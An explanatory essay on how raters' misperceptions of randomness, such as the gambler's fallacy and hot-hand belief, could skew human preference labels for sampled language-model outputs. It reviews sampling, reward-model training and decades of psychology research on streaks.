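# How human misjudgments of chance affect ratings of sampled AI outputs

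## Sampled outputs, ratings and chance

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write their answers partly by chance, so the same question can get a sound answer once and a wrong one a minute later. Developers use people's ratings of these answers to train and compare models. But people are poor judges of chance. They read meaning into runs of luck and expect luck to even out sooner than it does. These mistakes could affect the ratings.

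Suppose a rater asks a model four times to calculate a drug dose from a patient's weight. The first three answers are wrong. The fourth looks plausible, but checking it properly would take ten minutes. One rater will feel that the model is due for a good answer. Another will conclude that it is hopeless at doses, or that the company changed something overnight. A third rater will ignore the earlier failures and check the calculation. How sensible each reaction is depends partly on how the model produced the four answers.

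### Drawing an answer

A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text, and the model computes new scores for the next step.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, illustrate a single draw with a customer-service system that has four possible next moves: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification or deny the request. The raw scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The probability of option i is

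p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where z(i) is the option's score, the sum runs over all the options, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability spreads. At T = 1 the four moves have probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. At T = 0.5 the top move rises to 87%. At T = 2 it falls to 45%, and denying the request, a 2% accident before, now happens 8% of the time.

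The rater reads a sampled output, one answer drawn at random from the many that the model could give to the same prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences of only twenty tokens. The draw of a single token matters little in itself, but it changes the text on which all later draws depend, so an unlucky token near the start can lead to a very different answer.

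At a temperature of zero, the software usually picks the highest-scoring token every time instead of drawing at random. This makes answers more alike, but not necessarily good. If the most likely answer to the dose question is wrong, a rater who asks four times will probably get the same wrong answer each time. The text can still vary at zero because servers process many users' requests together, and the mix of requests in a batch can slightly change the calculations, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. Developers also cannot always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets it can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model launched in October 2026.

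### Separate conversations and later turns

Two sampled outputs are independent if, for a given model and prompt, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Answers from separate conversations come close to this, because when the rater pastes the same question into a new window, the software draws with new random numbers. However, a chatbot with a memory feature may carry notes from the earlier conversation into the new one, which changes the prompt. If the software reuses its random seed, the starting value from which it computes its "random" numbers, the second answer may be a copy of the first.

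Raters in paid annotation work also tend to move from one prompt to another, and prompts differ in difficulty. Three failures in a row may simply mean that three hard questions came in a row. Failures can cluster this way even when the outputs are sampled independently.

Within one conversation, however, later answers depend on earlier ones. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training models with human feedback, Lambert explains that the software packs the entire history into one token sequence, so the model's earlier answers are part of the input for the next one. For *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), researchers planted errors in the record of a long task and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they planted, the lower the accuracy, and larger models were no less prone to this. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traces roughly 70% to 90% of the errors in multi-turn conversations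 to the model's previous responses, some of which were wrong and others correct on their face but misleading for what came next. More recently, *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reported that a model's own earlier answers steer its later ones in all 22 models tested, even without a request for consistency from the user or in the instructions.

The three wrong doses give the rater good reason to doubt the fourth if they appear earlier in the same conversation, but not if they came from separate conversations and the rater already knows how often the model gets doses right.

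### What the rater records

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the most common form of feedback as a choice between two answers to the same prompt, often on a graded scale. A five-point version runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". In its early work, Anthropic used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favor one answer, and then reduced the result to a win or loss for training. A rater may instead score one answer from 1 to 5, or click a thumb up or down, which Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, describes as a single bit. Most teams train on choices and keep scores as a supplement.

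A preference label records which of two outputs a rater chose. The label is relative. For example, if both outputs give a wrong dose, it marks the less wrong one.

Developers use these labels to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which outputs people will prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

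P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

When the two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher and 88% if A scores two points higher. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the prediction. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the penalty −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the labels. The penalty is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer one point higher than the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower, so training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other. The language model then learns to write answers that score well.

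The formula has no term for what the rater saw just before. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, call a label "a situated record of comparative judgment" and point out that the standard method treats disagreement as noise around one stable preference. They focus on distress and strain among annotators, whose effect they hypothesize but have not measured. But the reward model learns from anything that influences a rater's choice, including a mistaken belief about streaks, as if it were a fact about the two answers.

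### How much human ratings still matter

Human raters supply a smaller share of the feedback than they once did. Lambert says in *Lecture 7* that feedback from AI models became the default. Price explains much of this, since one human preference costs about $1 to $10 or more, while one from a model costs less than a cent. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer instead of a rater. But Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, note that many realistic language tasks lack a reliable checker, and they see reliance on human feedback growing as a result. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) likewise describes most model providers as heavily dependent on human feedback.

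These accounts are hard to reconcile because the companies publish little. Lambert says that the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown, but reports elsewhere that leading labs treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. One plausible arrangement is that people judge the hard cases and models extend those judgements to the rest. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a similar approach, using proxy reward models to extend expert feedback on a small number of outputs. On a small open model learning creative writing, they matched the full result with a third of the expert samples, and recovered 80% of it with as little as a twentieth. If models extend human judgements in this way, they presumably extend the mistaken ones too.

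### Three questions behind one rating

A rater who looks at the fourth dose may be judging whether this answer is good, how often the model gives good answers, or whether the model has changed. The rating form normally covers only the first of these.

Chance determined which answer the model produced, but the dose in that answer is either right or wrong. A rater who can check the dose can label the answer correctly without considering chance. Problems arise when checking is slow or beyond the rater's competence, because it is then tempting to judge the answer by the model's record instead of doing the calculation.

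A handful of answers gives a rough estimate of how often a model answers well. A model that succeeds 70% of the time will get five or fewer right out of ten about 15% of the time, and nine or ten right about as often. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed thirteen researchers who work with language models. They knew the problem well, and many drew five to ten answers before forming an opinion of a prompt. One complained that a "single output from model A could have also come from model B".

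Past failures are evidence about a model's accuracy even when the draws are independent. Suppose the rater thinks it equally likely that the model gets 70% of doses right or only 40%. Three failures in a row have a probability of 0.3³ = 0.027 for the better model and 0.6³ = 0.216 for the weaker one. The odds are now eight to one that this is the weaker model, and the chance that the fourth answer is right drops from 55% to about 43%. The estimate drops because the rater has learned about the model, not because the failures affected the fourth draw. A rater who had already seen hundreds of the model's answers would learn very little from three more.

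To judge whether the model has changed, a rater has to compare two series of answers, and chance affects both. Lambert explains that teams want labels on answers from the current version of their model, that a typical contract delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks, and that Meta's Llama 2 went through fourteen stages of collection. So the model a rater sees may well differ from last week's. But a short streak is weak evidence of a change, because an unchanged model often produces short streaks too.

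### How common runs are

A run, or streak, is several identical outcomes in a row. In 20 flips of a fair coin, the probability of a run of at least four, heads or tails, is about 0.77, and the probability of a run of at least five is about 0.46. Most people would guess lower. A run of four is likely because only three flips have to match the one before, each with a probability of one half, and the run could start at any of 17 places in the sequence.

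For the model that gets 70% of answers right, write q(n) for the probability that n independent tries contain no three failures in a row. The streak first appears at try n if the last three tries fail, the one before them succeeds, and the tries before that contain no such streak. This gives

q(n) = q(n−1) − 0.7 × 0.3³ × q(n−4)

starting from q(0) = q(1) = q(2) = 1 and q(3) = 0.973. After 50 steps q is about 0.38, so the chance of meeting three straight failures somewhere in 50 tries is about 0.62. The same calculation for other success rates and lengths gives the following chances of at least one such streak.

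| Success rate | 20 tries | 50 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 70% | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.79 | 0.98 | over 0.99 |

The 0.027 from the dose example and the 0.62 here describe the same model. The first is the chance that three answers chosen in advance all fail, and the second is the chance that three in a row fail at some point in a 50-answer session, which is how raters come across streaks. If a hundred raters each judge 50 answers from this model, about 62 of them will see it fail three times in a row, even though its failure rate stays at 30% throughout.

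People misjudge such runs in two opposite ways. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of independent outcomes makes the opposite outcome more likely next, for example that a model is due to give a right dose after three wrong ones. The hot-hand belief, named after basketball players who seem unable to miss, is that a run of successes makes another success more likely. People can likewise feel that a player or a model has gone cold after a run of failures. The gambler's fallacy is always an error because the outcomes are independent by definition, but the hot-hand belief is an error only to the extent that one success doesn't make another more likely. In the later turns of a conversation, a model's earlier failures do tend to make further failures more likely.

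The experiments on these beliefs used coin flips, sport, court decisions and older annotation tasks. Nobody appears to have measured either belief directly in preference data for language models, so their effect there has to be inferred. In the dose example, a rater who thinks a good answer is due will be inclined to pass the fourth dose unchecked, and one who thinks the model is on a bad streak will be inclined to fail it. A rater who spends the ten minutes checking the sum can still label the answer correctly while holding either belief.

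## How people judge random sequences, and why

Psychologists have studied people's sense of chance since the early 1950s, mostly with coin flips, for which the right answer is easy to work out. They ask people to make up a random sequence, judge how random a given sequence looks, or predict the next outcome. In the first two tasks, people on average expect more switching between outcomes than chance produces. In the third, they expect a run to end in some conditions and continue in others. Researchers still disagree about why.

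The usual measure is the alternation rate, the share of steps at which the outcome changes. A sequence of n outcomes with r runs (a single outcome can be a run) changes r − 1 times in n − 1 steps, so its rate is (r − 1)/(n − 1). HHTHHHT has seven outcomes in four runs, so its rate is 3/6, or 0.5, which is the average for a fair coin.

### Making up a sequence

People who try to imitate coin flips switch between heads and tails too often. Falk and Konold (1997), in *Making Sense of Randomness*, gathered results from experiments in which people produced between 10 and 300 imaginary outcomes. The average alternation rates ranged from 0.56 to 0.61, compared with the 0.5 expected from a fair coin.

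Long runs are much less common when a sequence switches between two outcomes 60% of the time instead of 50%. After any given outcome, the probability that a fair coin repeats it on the next three flips is 0.5³, or 0.125. For a source that switches 60% of the time, the probability is 0.4³, or 0.064, so four identical outcomes in a row are about half as common as with a fair coin.

People avoid long runs even more than their overall rate of switching suggests. Farmer, Warren and Hahn (2017), in *Who "Believes" in the Gambler's Fallacy and Why?*, had 118 students and staff at the University of Manchester type 200 imaginary coin flips, at about one a second. Each letter replaced the last on the screen, so nobody could look back. Participants switched between heads and tails about 60% of the time, as usual. But they typed HHHT or TTTH about twice as often as HHHH or TTTT. A source that switched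 60% of the time regardless of what came before would produce the first pair only 1.5 times as often as the second, so people must have become more likely to switch as a run grew.

People who switch too often when they make up a sequence don't necessarily believe the gambler's fallacy. Falk and Konold warn that someone may recognise randomness perfectly well and still be unable to produce it, just as many people can recognise a scene that they cannot draw. Limited memory alone might account for some of the extra switching. Kareev suggested in 1992 that people try to keep heads and tails balanced within the few flips they can hold in mind. Balancing a shorter stretch takes more switching. Neighbouring flips differ 5/9 of the time on average in ten flips with exactly five heads, and 2/3 of the time in four flips with two heads. So a person who knows that heads and tails should come out about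 even, but can keep track of only a short stretch, will switch too much without believing that tails is ever due. Motivation matters too. People produced sequences closer to chance when Budescu and Rapoport had them play a competitive game in which acting randomly was the best strategy.

Farmer and colleagues also asked their 118 participants directly what was likely to follow five heads in a row, and only 27 said that tails was more likely than heads. These 27 had alternated no more than the rest, so a person's alternation rate is a poor guide to what they believe.

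### Recognising one

People can judge whether a finished sequence looks random without being able to produce a random one themselves. In a 1975 study that Falk and Konold summarise, Falk had 219 people rate the randomness of 21-symbol sequences on a scale from 1 to 20. The sequences' alternation rates ranged from 0.1 to 1.0, and the average rating was highest at a rate of 0.6. Ratings of black-and-white grids of 100 cells peaked at about the same alternation rate. In most other studies of this kind, the sequences that looked most random had rates between about 0.57 and 0.65, but in one where people sorted sequences into "chance", "streak" and "alternate", the rate was 0.7 to 0.8. In an experiment by Lisanby and Lockhead (1991), judges called sequences random more often when a person had made them up than when a random process had generated them.

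In the best-known recognition experiment, Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *Subjective Probability*, asked people to estimate how many of a city's six-child families had a given order of boys and girls. Reimers, Donkin and Le Pelley (2018), in *Perceptions of randomness in binary sequences*, recount that people judged the order BGBBBB to be much rarer than GBGBBG. They also judged BBBGGG to be rarer than GBGBBG, although both have three boys and three girls. If boys and girls are equally likely and births are independent, each of the three orders has a probability of 1/64.

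Kahneman and Tversky attributed both errors to representativeness, the tendency to judge how likely a sequence is by how much it looks like the process behind it. A fair process gives equal numbers in the long run and no pattern, so people expect even six births to look balanced and disordered. This is an instance of what they had earlier called the law of small numbers, the mistaken belief that even a short sample will closely resemble its source. This belief also leads to the gambler's fallacy. After HHHH, a tail would make the sequence look more like a fair coin's, so a tail seems more likely than another head.

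Falk and Konold find this convincing as a description but weak as a theory. It implies that people will prefer too much alternation, but not how much, because it doesn't specify how short a stretch has to look balanced or how balanced it has to look. They propose instead that people try to compress the sequence in their heads and call it random when they fail. The idea comes from a branch of mathematics that measures a sequence's randomness by the length of the shortest computer program that can reproduce it. For example, a short instruction can reproduce 21 symbols that alternate OXOXOX throughout, but an irregular sequence has to be copied out in full.

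Compression by itself doesn't explain why the peak lies above 0.5. A sequence that alternates 40% of the time is just as predictable from one symbol to the next as one that alternates 60% of the time, but people apparently can't exploit both equally well. "Four Xs" is an easy chunk to remember, while "XO three times" takes more counting, so sequences with a lot of alternation feel more complicated than they are.

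In a first test, ten people studied ten sequences of 21 symbols until they could type each from memory. The sequence with an alternation rate of 0.7 took them longest. Memorising times had a correlation of 0.89 with the randomness ratings from Falk's earlier study, compared with 0.54 for a statistical measure of how unpredictable the sequences really were. Three further experiments, which also had people copy sequences or guess how hard they would be to copy or memorise, gave similar results. These findings largely explain why rates of 0.6 to 0.7 look most random. They don't establish that people try to encode a sequence before judging it, because a sequence that looks messy for some other reason would probably also be hard to memorise.

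### Predicting the next outcome

A rater who wonders whether the fourth dose will be right is making a prediction. Most older prediction experiments didn't reward correct answers, and the experimenters seldom learned how large people's errors were. In *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2018) tried to fix both problems. They had a computer simulate a million sets of ten fair coin flips, told people about the simulation, and asked questions such as what percentage of the sets that began with three heads had heads on the next flip. The right answer to each of these questions is 50%. More accurate answers brought a better chance of a cash prize, though Benjamin and his colleagues concede that the incentive was weak.

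Among 308 students at Berkeley, the average answer was 45% after one head and fell steadily to 35% after nine. Among 104 food court customers in Pittsburgh, it fell from 46% to 32%, but some seem to have misunderstood the question. Without those people, it fell from 48% to 37%.

Few individual students fit these averages. The median answer was 50% after every run, and 44% of the students correctly answered 50% to every question. Of the other 171 students, about two thirds never went above 50%, and none consistently stayed at or above it. Their errors were mostly in one direction, so they did not cancel out. If raters differ in the same way, a few who make such errors could shift the average of many ratings.

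All these people knew that the coin was fair, but Rao and Hastie (2023), in *Predicting Outcomes in a Sequence of Binary Events*, varied what people knew. In six experiments, 1,351 online participants each watched 18 sequences of eight outcomes, shown one at a time, and predicted the ninth outcome. Six of the sequences ended in runs of two to seven identical outcomes, and the other twelve ended in a switch. The outcomes were draws from a bingo cage (with each ball put back), quarterly rises and falls in an investment analyst's portfolio, or rises and falls in a company's share price. Some participants learned nothing about the base rate (how often each outcome occurred). Others learned that it was exactly 50%, or that it was 25%, 50% or 75% with equal probability. In half of the experiments, participants gave their prediction as a percentage, and in the other half they chose between the two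 outcomes.

| What people knew about the base rate | Answers as a percentage | Answers as a choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Expected repetition rose by about 5 points for each extra outcome in the run, for all three sources | Most people chose repetition from runs of four (analyst, shares) or five (cage) |
| Exactly 50% | Cage: below 50% after every run. Analyst and shares: above 50% from runs of four | Cage: only 20% to 30% chose repetition after any run. Analyst and shares: rose to about half |
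| 25%, 50% or 75%, equally likely | Rose towards 75% for all three sources | Rose between runs of two and three, then changed little in most cases |

What people knew about the base rate affected their predictions more than the kind of source did. With no information about the rate, most people expected runs to continue, even when the outcomes came from a bingo cage. They were right, because six red balls in a row are good evidence that the cage holds mostly red balls. When people knew the three possible rates, their percentages stayed fairly close to what probability theory prescribes, although those who judged analysts went above 75% after long runs, which none of the possible rates could justify. A clear gambler's fallacy appeared only for the cage with exactly 50 red and 50 blue balls. In that case, 54% of the participants who gave percentages lowered their estimate as the run grew, compared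 with 20% when they didn't know what was in the cage.

Raters seldom know how often a model gives good answers, so this evidence suggests that most of them would expect a run of failures to continue. This is an inference, because the experiments involved bingo cages and imaginary analysts, not language models.

In all three conditions, people who had to choose an outcome were less likely to favor repetition than people who gave a percentage. Rao and Hastie had expected a similar effect where the rate was fixed, because they thought a numerical scale would make people think more analytically and remind them of the 50%. A simpler reason is that someone who puts the chance of another red ball at 48% shows almost no bias on a scale, but will pick blue every time if forced to choose.

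Having to choose may even bring out a leaning that the person does not endorse. When Farmer and colleagues asked people how they would bet after five heads, 80% said tails, yet three quarters of those people also said that heads and tails were equally likely. If the odds are even, neither bet is better, so people can go with a vague feeling. A rater who can't tell which of two answers is better may do the same.

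Some earlier studies that Rao and Hastie review found that the same people made both errors, expecting a short run to end and a long one to continue. The choice experiments show part of this pattern. When people knew nothing about the base rate, only about a third chose repetition after a run of two, but a majority did after runs of four or five. People did not make this switch when the cage had a fixed 50% rate. Neither did the Berkeley students, whose estimates were still falling after nine heads. People seem to switch only when they have some doubt about the base rate.

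### Rabin's urn

Representativeness does not readily explain why the same person would first bet against a run and then with it. Rao and Hastie prefer the economist Matthew Rabin's 2002 model, a mathematical version of the law of small numbers. In this model, people reason correctly except that they picture a random source as a small urn from which someone draws balls without putting them back.

Suppose someone pictures a source with a 50% success rate as an urn of ten balls, five marked "success" and five marked "failure". After three successes, only two of the seven remaining balls are marked "success", so they commit the gambler's fallacy and put the chance of a fourth success at 2/7, or 29%, instead of 50%.

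Now suppose that the believer doesn't know whether the success rate is 50% or 80%, and at first considers both equally likely. The 80% urn has eight success balls. The probabilities of three successes in a row are

80% source: 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 = 336/720, or about 0.47

50% source: 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 = 60/720, or about 0.08

The believer concludes that the odds are 336 to 60, or 5.6 to 1, in favor of the better source. The correct odds are 0.8³ to 0.5³, or 0.512 to 0.125, which is about 4.1 to 1. The believer overreacts because they expect a mediocre source to have produced a failure by now. The error grows quickly. After five successes, the believer's odds are 56 to 1, while the correct odds are about 10.5 to 1.

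So a single mistake can lead people to opposite predictions. After a short run, they mostly still trust the base rate and expect the run to end. After a long run, they may come to doubt the base rate, revise it too far, and expect the run to continue.

The same arithmetic applies to the three wrong doses, where the correct odds were 8 to 1 that the model gets 40% of doses right rather than 70%. Someone who treats the answers as draws without replacement from a ten-ball urn would multiply 6 × 5 × 4 for the weaker model and 3 × 2 × 1 for the better one, and get odds of 20 to 1.

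An urn of ten balls eventually runs out. After five successes the 50% urn has no success balls left, and a sixth success would be impossible, so the believer has to refill the urn at some point. A later model by Rabin and Dimitri Vayanos avoids the problem by letting the influence of past outcomes fade. For a coin that the person takes to be fair, the perceived chance of heads after m heads in a row is

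p = 1/2 − (α/2)(δ + δ² + … + δᵐ)

Here α is the strength of the fallacy, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, controls how slowly older flips lose their influence. Rabin and Vayanos estimated α at about 0.2 and δ at about 0.7 from an older experiment. With those values, p is 43% after one head and 35% after three, and it never falls below about 27%. Benjamin and colleagues estimated α at between 0.02 and 0.16 from their own data, which suggests a weaker fallacy than the older experiment did.

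Rao and Hastie designed their experiments partly to test Rabin's model, in which a known base rate produces the gambler's fallacy and an unknown one produces expectations of repetition. People's expectations about the bingo cage fit the model in both conditions. Their expectations about the analyst and the shares did not, because they came to expect repetition even after learning that the rate was exactly 50%. Rao and Hastie argue that people took this figure for an average over good and bad spells, which an analyst can have and a bingo cage can't. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the model less predictive because, as they acknowledge, researchers can't use the model to determine beforehand which base rates people will accept as fixed.

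### What a short memory sees

In 2009, Ulrike Hahn and Paul Warren argued instead that people's sense of chance may fit the small part of it that they see. Warren, Gostoli and colleagues (2017), in *A Re-Examination of “Bias” in Human Randomness Perception*, explain the argument with a person who goes through a sequence of limited length one outcome at a time, holding about the last four outcomes in mind.

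Twenty flips contain 17 such windows, and any given pattern of four has a 1/16 chance of filling each one. HHHH and HHHT therefore both appear 17/16 times on average. But HHHT appears at least once in about 75% of 20-flip sequences, and HHHH in only about 47%. (The 77% given earlier for a run of four in 20 flips counted tails as well.) The percentages differ because HHHH can overlap with itself and HHHT can't. Five heads in a row contain HHHH twice and six contain it three times, so its appearances are concentrated in fewer sequences.

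Someone who has watched many short series of coin flips, and remembers only which patterns turned up in each, will correctly remember HHHT from more of them than HHHH. On this account, people commit the gambler's fallacy when they treat that reasonable impression as a reason to bet on tails after three heads. The next flip is heads half the time, whatever came before.

To test the idea, Warren and colleagues had 12 students watch 600 random digits in blocks of 20 and then make up 600 of their own. The students looked biased by the usual measure, since a given run of four identical digits appeared about 0.7 times per block instead of the 1.06 expected by chance. But the researchers also counted how many blocks contained each pattern at least once. Across the 16 patterns of four digits, these counts correlated at 0.97 with those from a random source. A second experiment with 72 people gave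 similar results. How biased people look therefore depends a good deal on what researchers count. The students' sequences still differed from chance, mainly in having too few very long runs, which someone with a short memory rarely sees anyway.

### Doubt about the source

In *Bayesians Commit the Gambler's Fallacy* (2024), the philosopher Kevin Dorst argues that even people with no mistaken theory of chance would make the same predictions. Dorst imagines Bayesians, people who start with degrees of belief and revise them by the rules of probability. They know that two outcomes are equally common in the long run, but they don't know how each outcome depends on the last. The source may be steady, like a coin, or switchy, like a deck of cards, in which every red card drawn makes black more likely. It may also be sticky, like a player who is more likely to succeed after a success.

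A person's forecast after a run averages the chance of another repetition under the three kinds of source, weighted by how likely each kind seems. Suppose that chance is 40% for a switchy source, 50% for a steady one and 60% for a sticky one. A person who gives them weights of 40%, 40% and 20% puts the chance of repetition at 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.48. This person leans slightly towards a switch because a switchy source seems more likely than a sticky one.

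Dorst argues that people who watch a steady source come to think it is more likely to be switchy than sticky because its output looks more like a switchy source's. With both switchy and sticky sources, the chances of the next outcome move further from 50% as a run grows. But a switchy source cuts its runs short, so its chances keep returning to nearly even, while a sticky source prolongs its runs and its chances stay far from even. In sequences of 50 outcomes, the number of switches and the average run length overlap more between steady and switchy sources than between steady and sticky ones. On average, Dorst's Bayesians therefore rule out stickiness sooner. They would reach the truth with unlimited data and perfect memory, but with limited memory they continue to lean towards switching.

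The argument for this result works only if people suspect sources whose departures from even odds build up over a run, as they do in a deck of cards. If one suspected source always switched 60% of the time and the other always 40%, regardless of run length, a fair coin's output would be equally close to both, and the two doubts would cancel out on average.

Dorst claims several advantages over the rival accounts. The Bayesians in Dorst's account, like real people, expect short runs to end and long ones to continue, and they show more of the fallacy when they choose than when they give percentages. The account also fits how children develop. Very young children expect repetition, while the gambler's fallacy appears in elementary school and peaks among college students, which would be odd if it were merely a failure to think. Rao and Hastie suggest another reason for this pattern, which is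 that mathematics lessons teach children to expect small samples to mirror the whole. Finally, Dorst tries to explain how sensible people could arrive at their expectations, whereas Rabin simply assumes that people have a false picture of chance.

Doubt about the source is a less plausible explanation when the source is a fair coin. Benjamin and colleagues had told their participants that a computer was simulating the flips and that heads and tails were equally likely. Dorst points out that a coin tossed and caught by hand lands with the same side up as at the start about 51% of the time, which leaves some room for doubt about real coins, but an effect of one percentage point can't justify an estimate of 35% after nine heads.

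### Findings that separate the accounts

The accounts all predict the most common findings, such as people's judgment that HHHHH is unlikely. To choose between the accounts, researchers need cases in which the predictions differ.

Reimers and colleagues looked for such cases among short patterns. They told 149 people that a coin would be flipped 20 times and asked how likely a given pattern of four was to appear at least once. For patterns of five and six, they specified more flips. The frequencies that Hahn and Warren describe give the right answer to this question. HHHT, for instance, is more likely to appear than HHTH, because HHTH can overlap with itself, but people thought the opposite. Their ratings followed the balance of heads and tails, the alternation rate and, for some lengths, how hard the pattern was to describe. Combinations of these properties accounted for 92% to 98% of the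 differences in average ratings.

In a later experiment, 3,123 people each chose once between two patterns of five and earned a small bonus if theirs came up first. They picked the winner 51.5% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing. The true frequencies helped predict people's choices only when one of the two patterns was an unbroken run.

Hahn and Warren could reply that they had said only large differences in frequency would influence people, and that unbroken runs show the largest difference. Reimers and colleagues object that this claim is hard to test unless someone specifies how large the difference must be. Their results make it unlikely that people judge each pattern by remembering how often they have seen it. Experience could still have taught people a rough rule that chance looks balanced and irregular, which they then apply to every sequence.

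The best evidence for the role of experience comes from an experiment by Farmer and colleagues. After typing imaginary coin flips, three groups of participants watched the same 200 outcomes from a real random process, split into chunks by breaks of about a second. One group saw two chunks of 100, another saw twenty chunks of 10, and the third saw forty chunks of 5. Then everyone made up and judged sequences again.

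In the group with chunks of 100, the alternation rate fell to about 0.5. The ratio of unbroken runs of four to runs that ended after three, which would be 1 for a fair coin, rose by 0.35, to 0.77. With chunks of 5 it rose by only 0.05, to 0.45, and none of the changes in that group was statistically significant. The alternation rate that people judged most random changed in the same way. If people only expected every short stretch to resemble a long sequence, it isn't clear why a one-second break would matter. The sliding window explains the difference, because breaks cut long runs into pieces, but so does the simpler idea that people who see long runs without interruption learn that chance produces them. Farmer and colleagues tested people only right after they had watched the flips, so the effect may not last.

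A result from Benjamin and colleagues is hard to reconcile with any account that gives people a consistent picture of the source. They told the Berkeley students that five flips, picked at random from a set of a million, had all come up heads, and asked for the chance of heads on another flip picked at random from the same set. The average answer was about 40%, much the same as after five heads in a row. Flips that far apart don't affect each other, even in a deck-like process that corrects itself from one flip to the next. Rabin's and Dorst's models therefore both predict an answer of about 50%, and someone who suspected a biased coin should say more than 50%. An answer of 40% fits only the crude idea that any small group of flips should balance, regardless of where the flips come from.

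The participants also contradicted themselves. After nine heads, they thought a tenth head about half as likely as a tail, which makes HHHHHHHHHT twice as likely as ten heads. There are ten ways to get nine heads and one tail, and the others should seem at least as likely as this one, so they should have judged nine heads out of ten at least 20 times as likely as ten out of ten. Yet when the researchers asked directly how often each total occurred, the participants' answers implied a factor of about ten, which is correct. So they were roughly right about how many heads to expect in ten flips but wrong about the next flip. A rater might likewise have a fair idea of how many answers out of ten a model gets right and still misjudge how likely the next one is to be right.

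## The hot-hand debate and how to measure streaks

Belief in the hot hand is a mistake unless one success makes the next more likely. For about thirty years, most psychologists and economists believed that a 1985 study had settled the question for basketball. Then two economists found a bias in the study's method of counting streaks. Counting streaks the same way in a log of AI outputs introduces the same bias.

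### The 1985 study

Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky published *The Hot Hand in Basketball* in 1985. They asked 100 fans from Cornell and Stanford to imagine a player who makes half of all shots. On average, the fans expected this player to make 61% of shots right after a hit and 42% right after a miss. They expected a player who makes 70% of free throws to make 74% of second throws after making the first and 66% after missing it.

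The researchers then looked for the effect in professional games, using the records of nine Philadelphia 76ers from the 1980–81 season. The players shot worse after several hits in a row. Game records are hard to interpret, though, because opponents may guard a successful shooter more closely, and the shooter may attempt harder shots. Later researchers who accounted for this, even partly, no longer found the drop. Nobody defends against a free throw, so the original researchers also checked the free throws of nine Boston Celtics, and found no sign that the result of the first throw affected the second.

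Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky's best test of the hot hand was an experiment with 26 players from Cornell's teams, 14 men and 12 women. Nearly all took 100 shots from a distance at which they made about half, moving to a new spot after each shot. They hit 49% of shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses. The p-value was 0.49, meaning a gap at least this large would appear about half the time if streaks made no difference. The shooter and an observer also bet on each shot, but apparently neither could predict the hits.

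Gilovich and his colleagues called the hot hand "a powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". They argued that fans expect random sequences to alternate more often than they do, and so mistake ordinary runs of made shots for hot shooting.

### Why the count comes out too low

Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, showed that the 49% hit rate after three hits is an underestimate. Averaging each player's hit rate after a streak gives a result that is biased downward, even when every shot is independent.

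Three flips of a fair coin are enough to show this. They can produce eight equally likely sequences. The measure for each sequence is the share of heads among the flips that come right after a head.

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

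TTT and TTH drop out because they have no head in the first two flips. The average for the other six is (0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1)/6 = 5/12, or about 42%.

The flips are still independent. Of the eight flips in the table that follow a head, four are heads. The average falls below one half because it gives every sequence the same weight. HHH has two flips that follow a head, both heads, but it counts no more than HTT, which has only one, a tail. In general, when a head follows a head, the next flip is counted too, so each counted flip in that sequence has less weight in the average. A tail ends the streak, so it tends to be one of only a few counted flips in its sequence and to have more weight.

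Miller and Sanjurjo turn this into a bet. Someone flips a coin four times and writes down each flip that follows a head. A ticket pays $10 if more than half of the recorded flips are heads and nothing if fewer than half are. If exactly half are heads, or there is nothing to record, they start again. Of the 16 possible sequences, four win, six lose and six lead to a new round, so the ticket is worth $4, although it seems to be worth $5.

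For streaks of length one, *Alternative proof for the bias of the hot hand statistic* (2024) derives a short formula for the expected share of successes that follow a success:

p/(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹) − (1 − p)/(n − 1)

Here p is the probability of success and n is the length of the sequence. With p = 1/2 and n = 3, this gives 2/3 − 1/4 = 5/12. It gives 44.5% for ten flips and 49.5% for a hundred, so the bias for single successes soon becomes small as the sequence gets longer.

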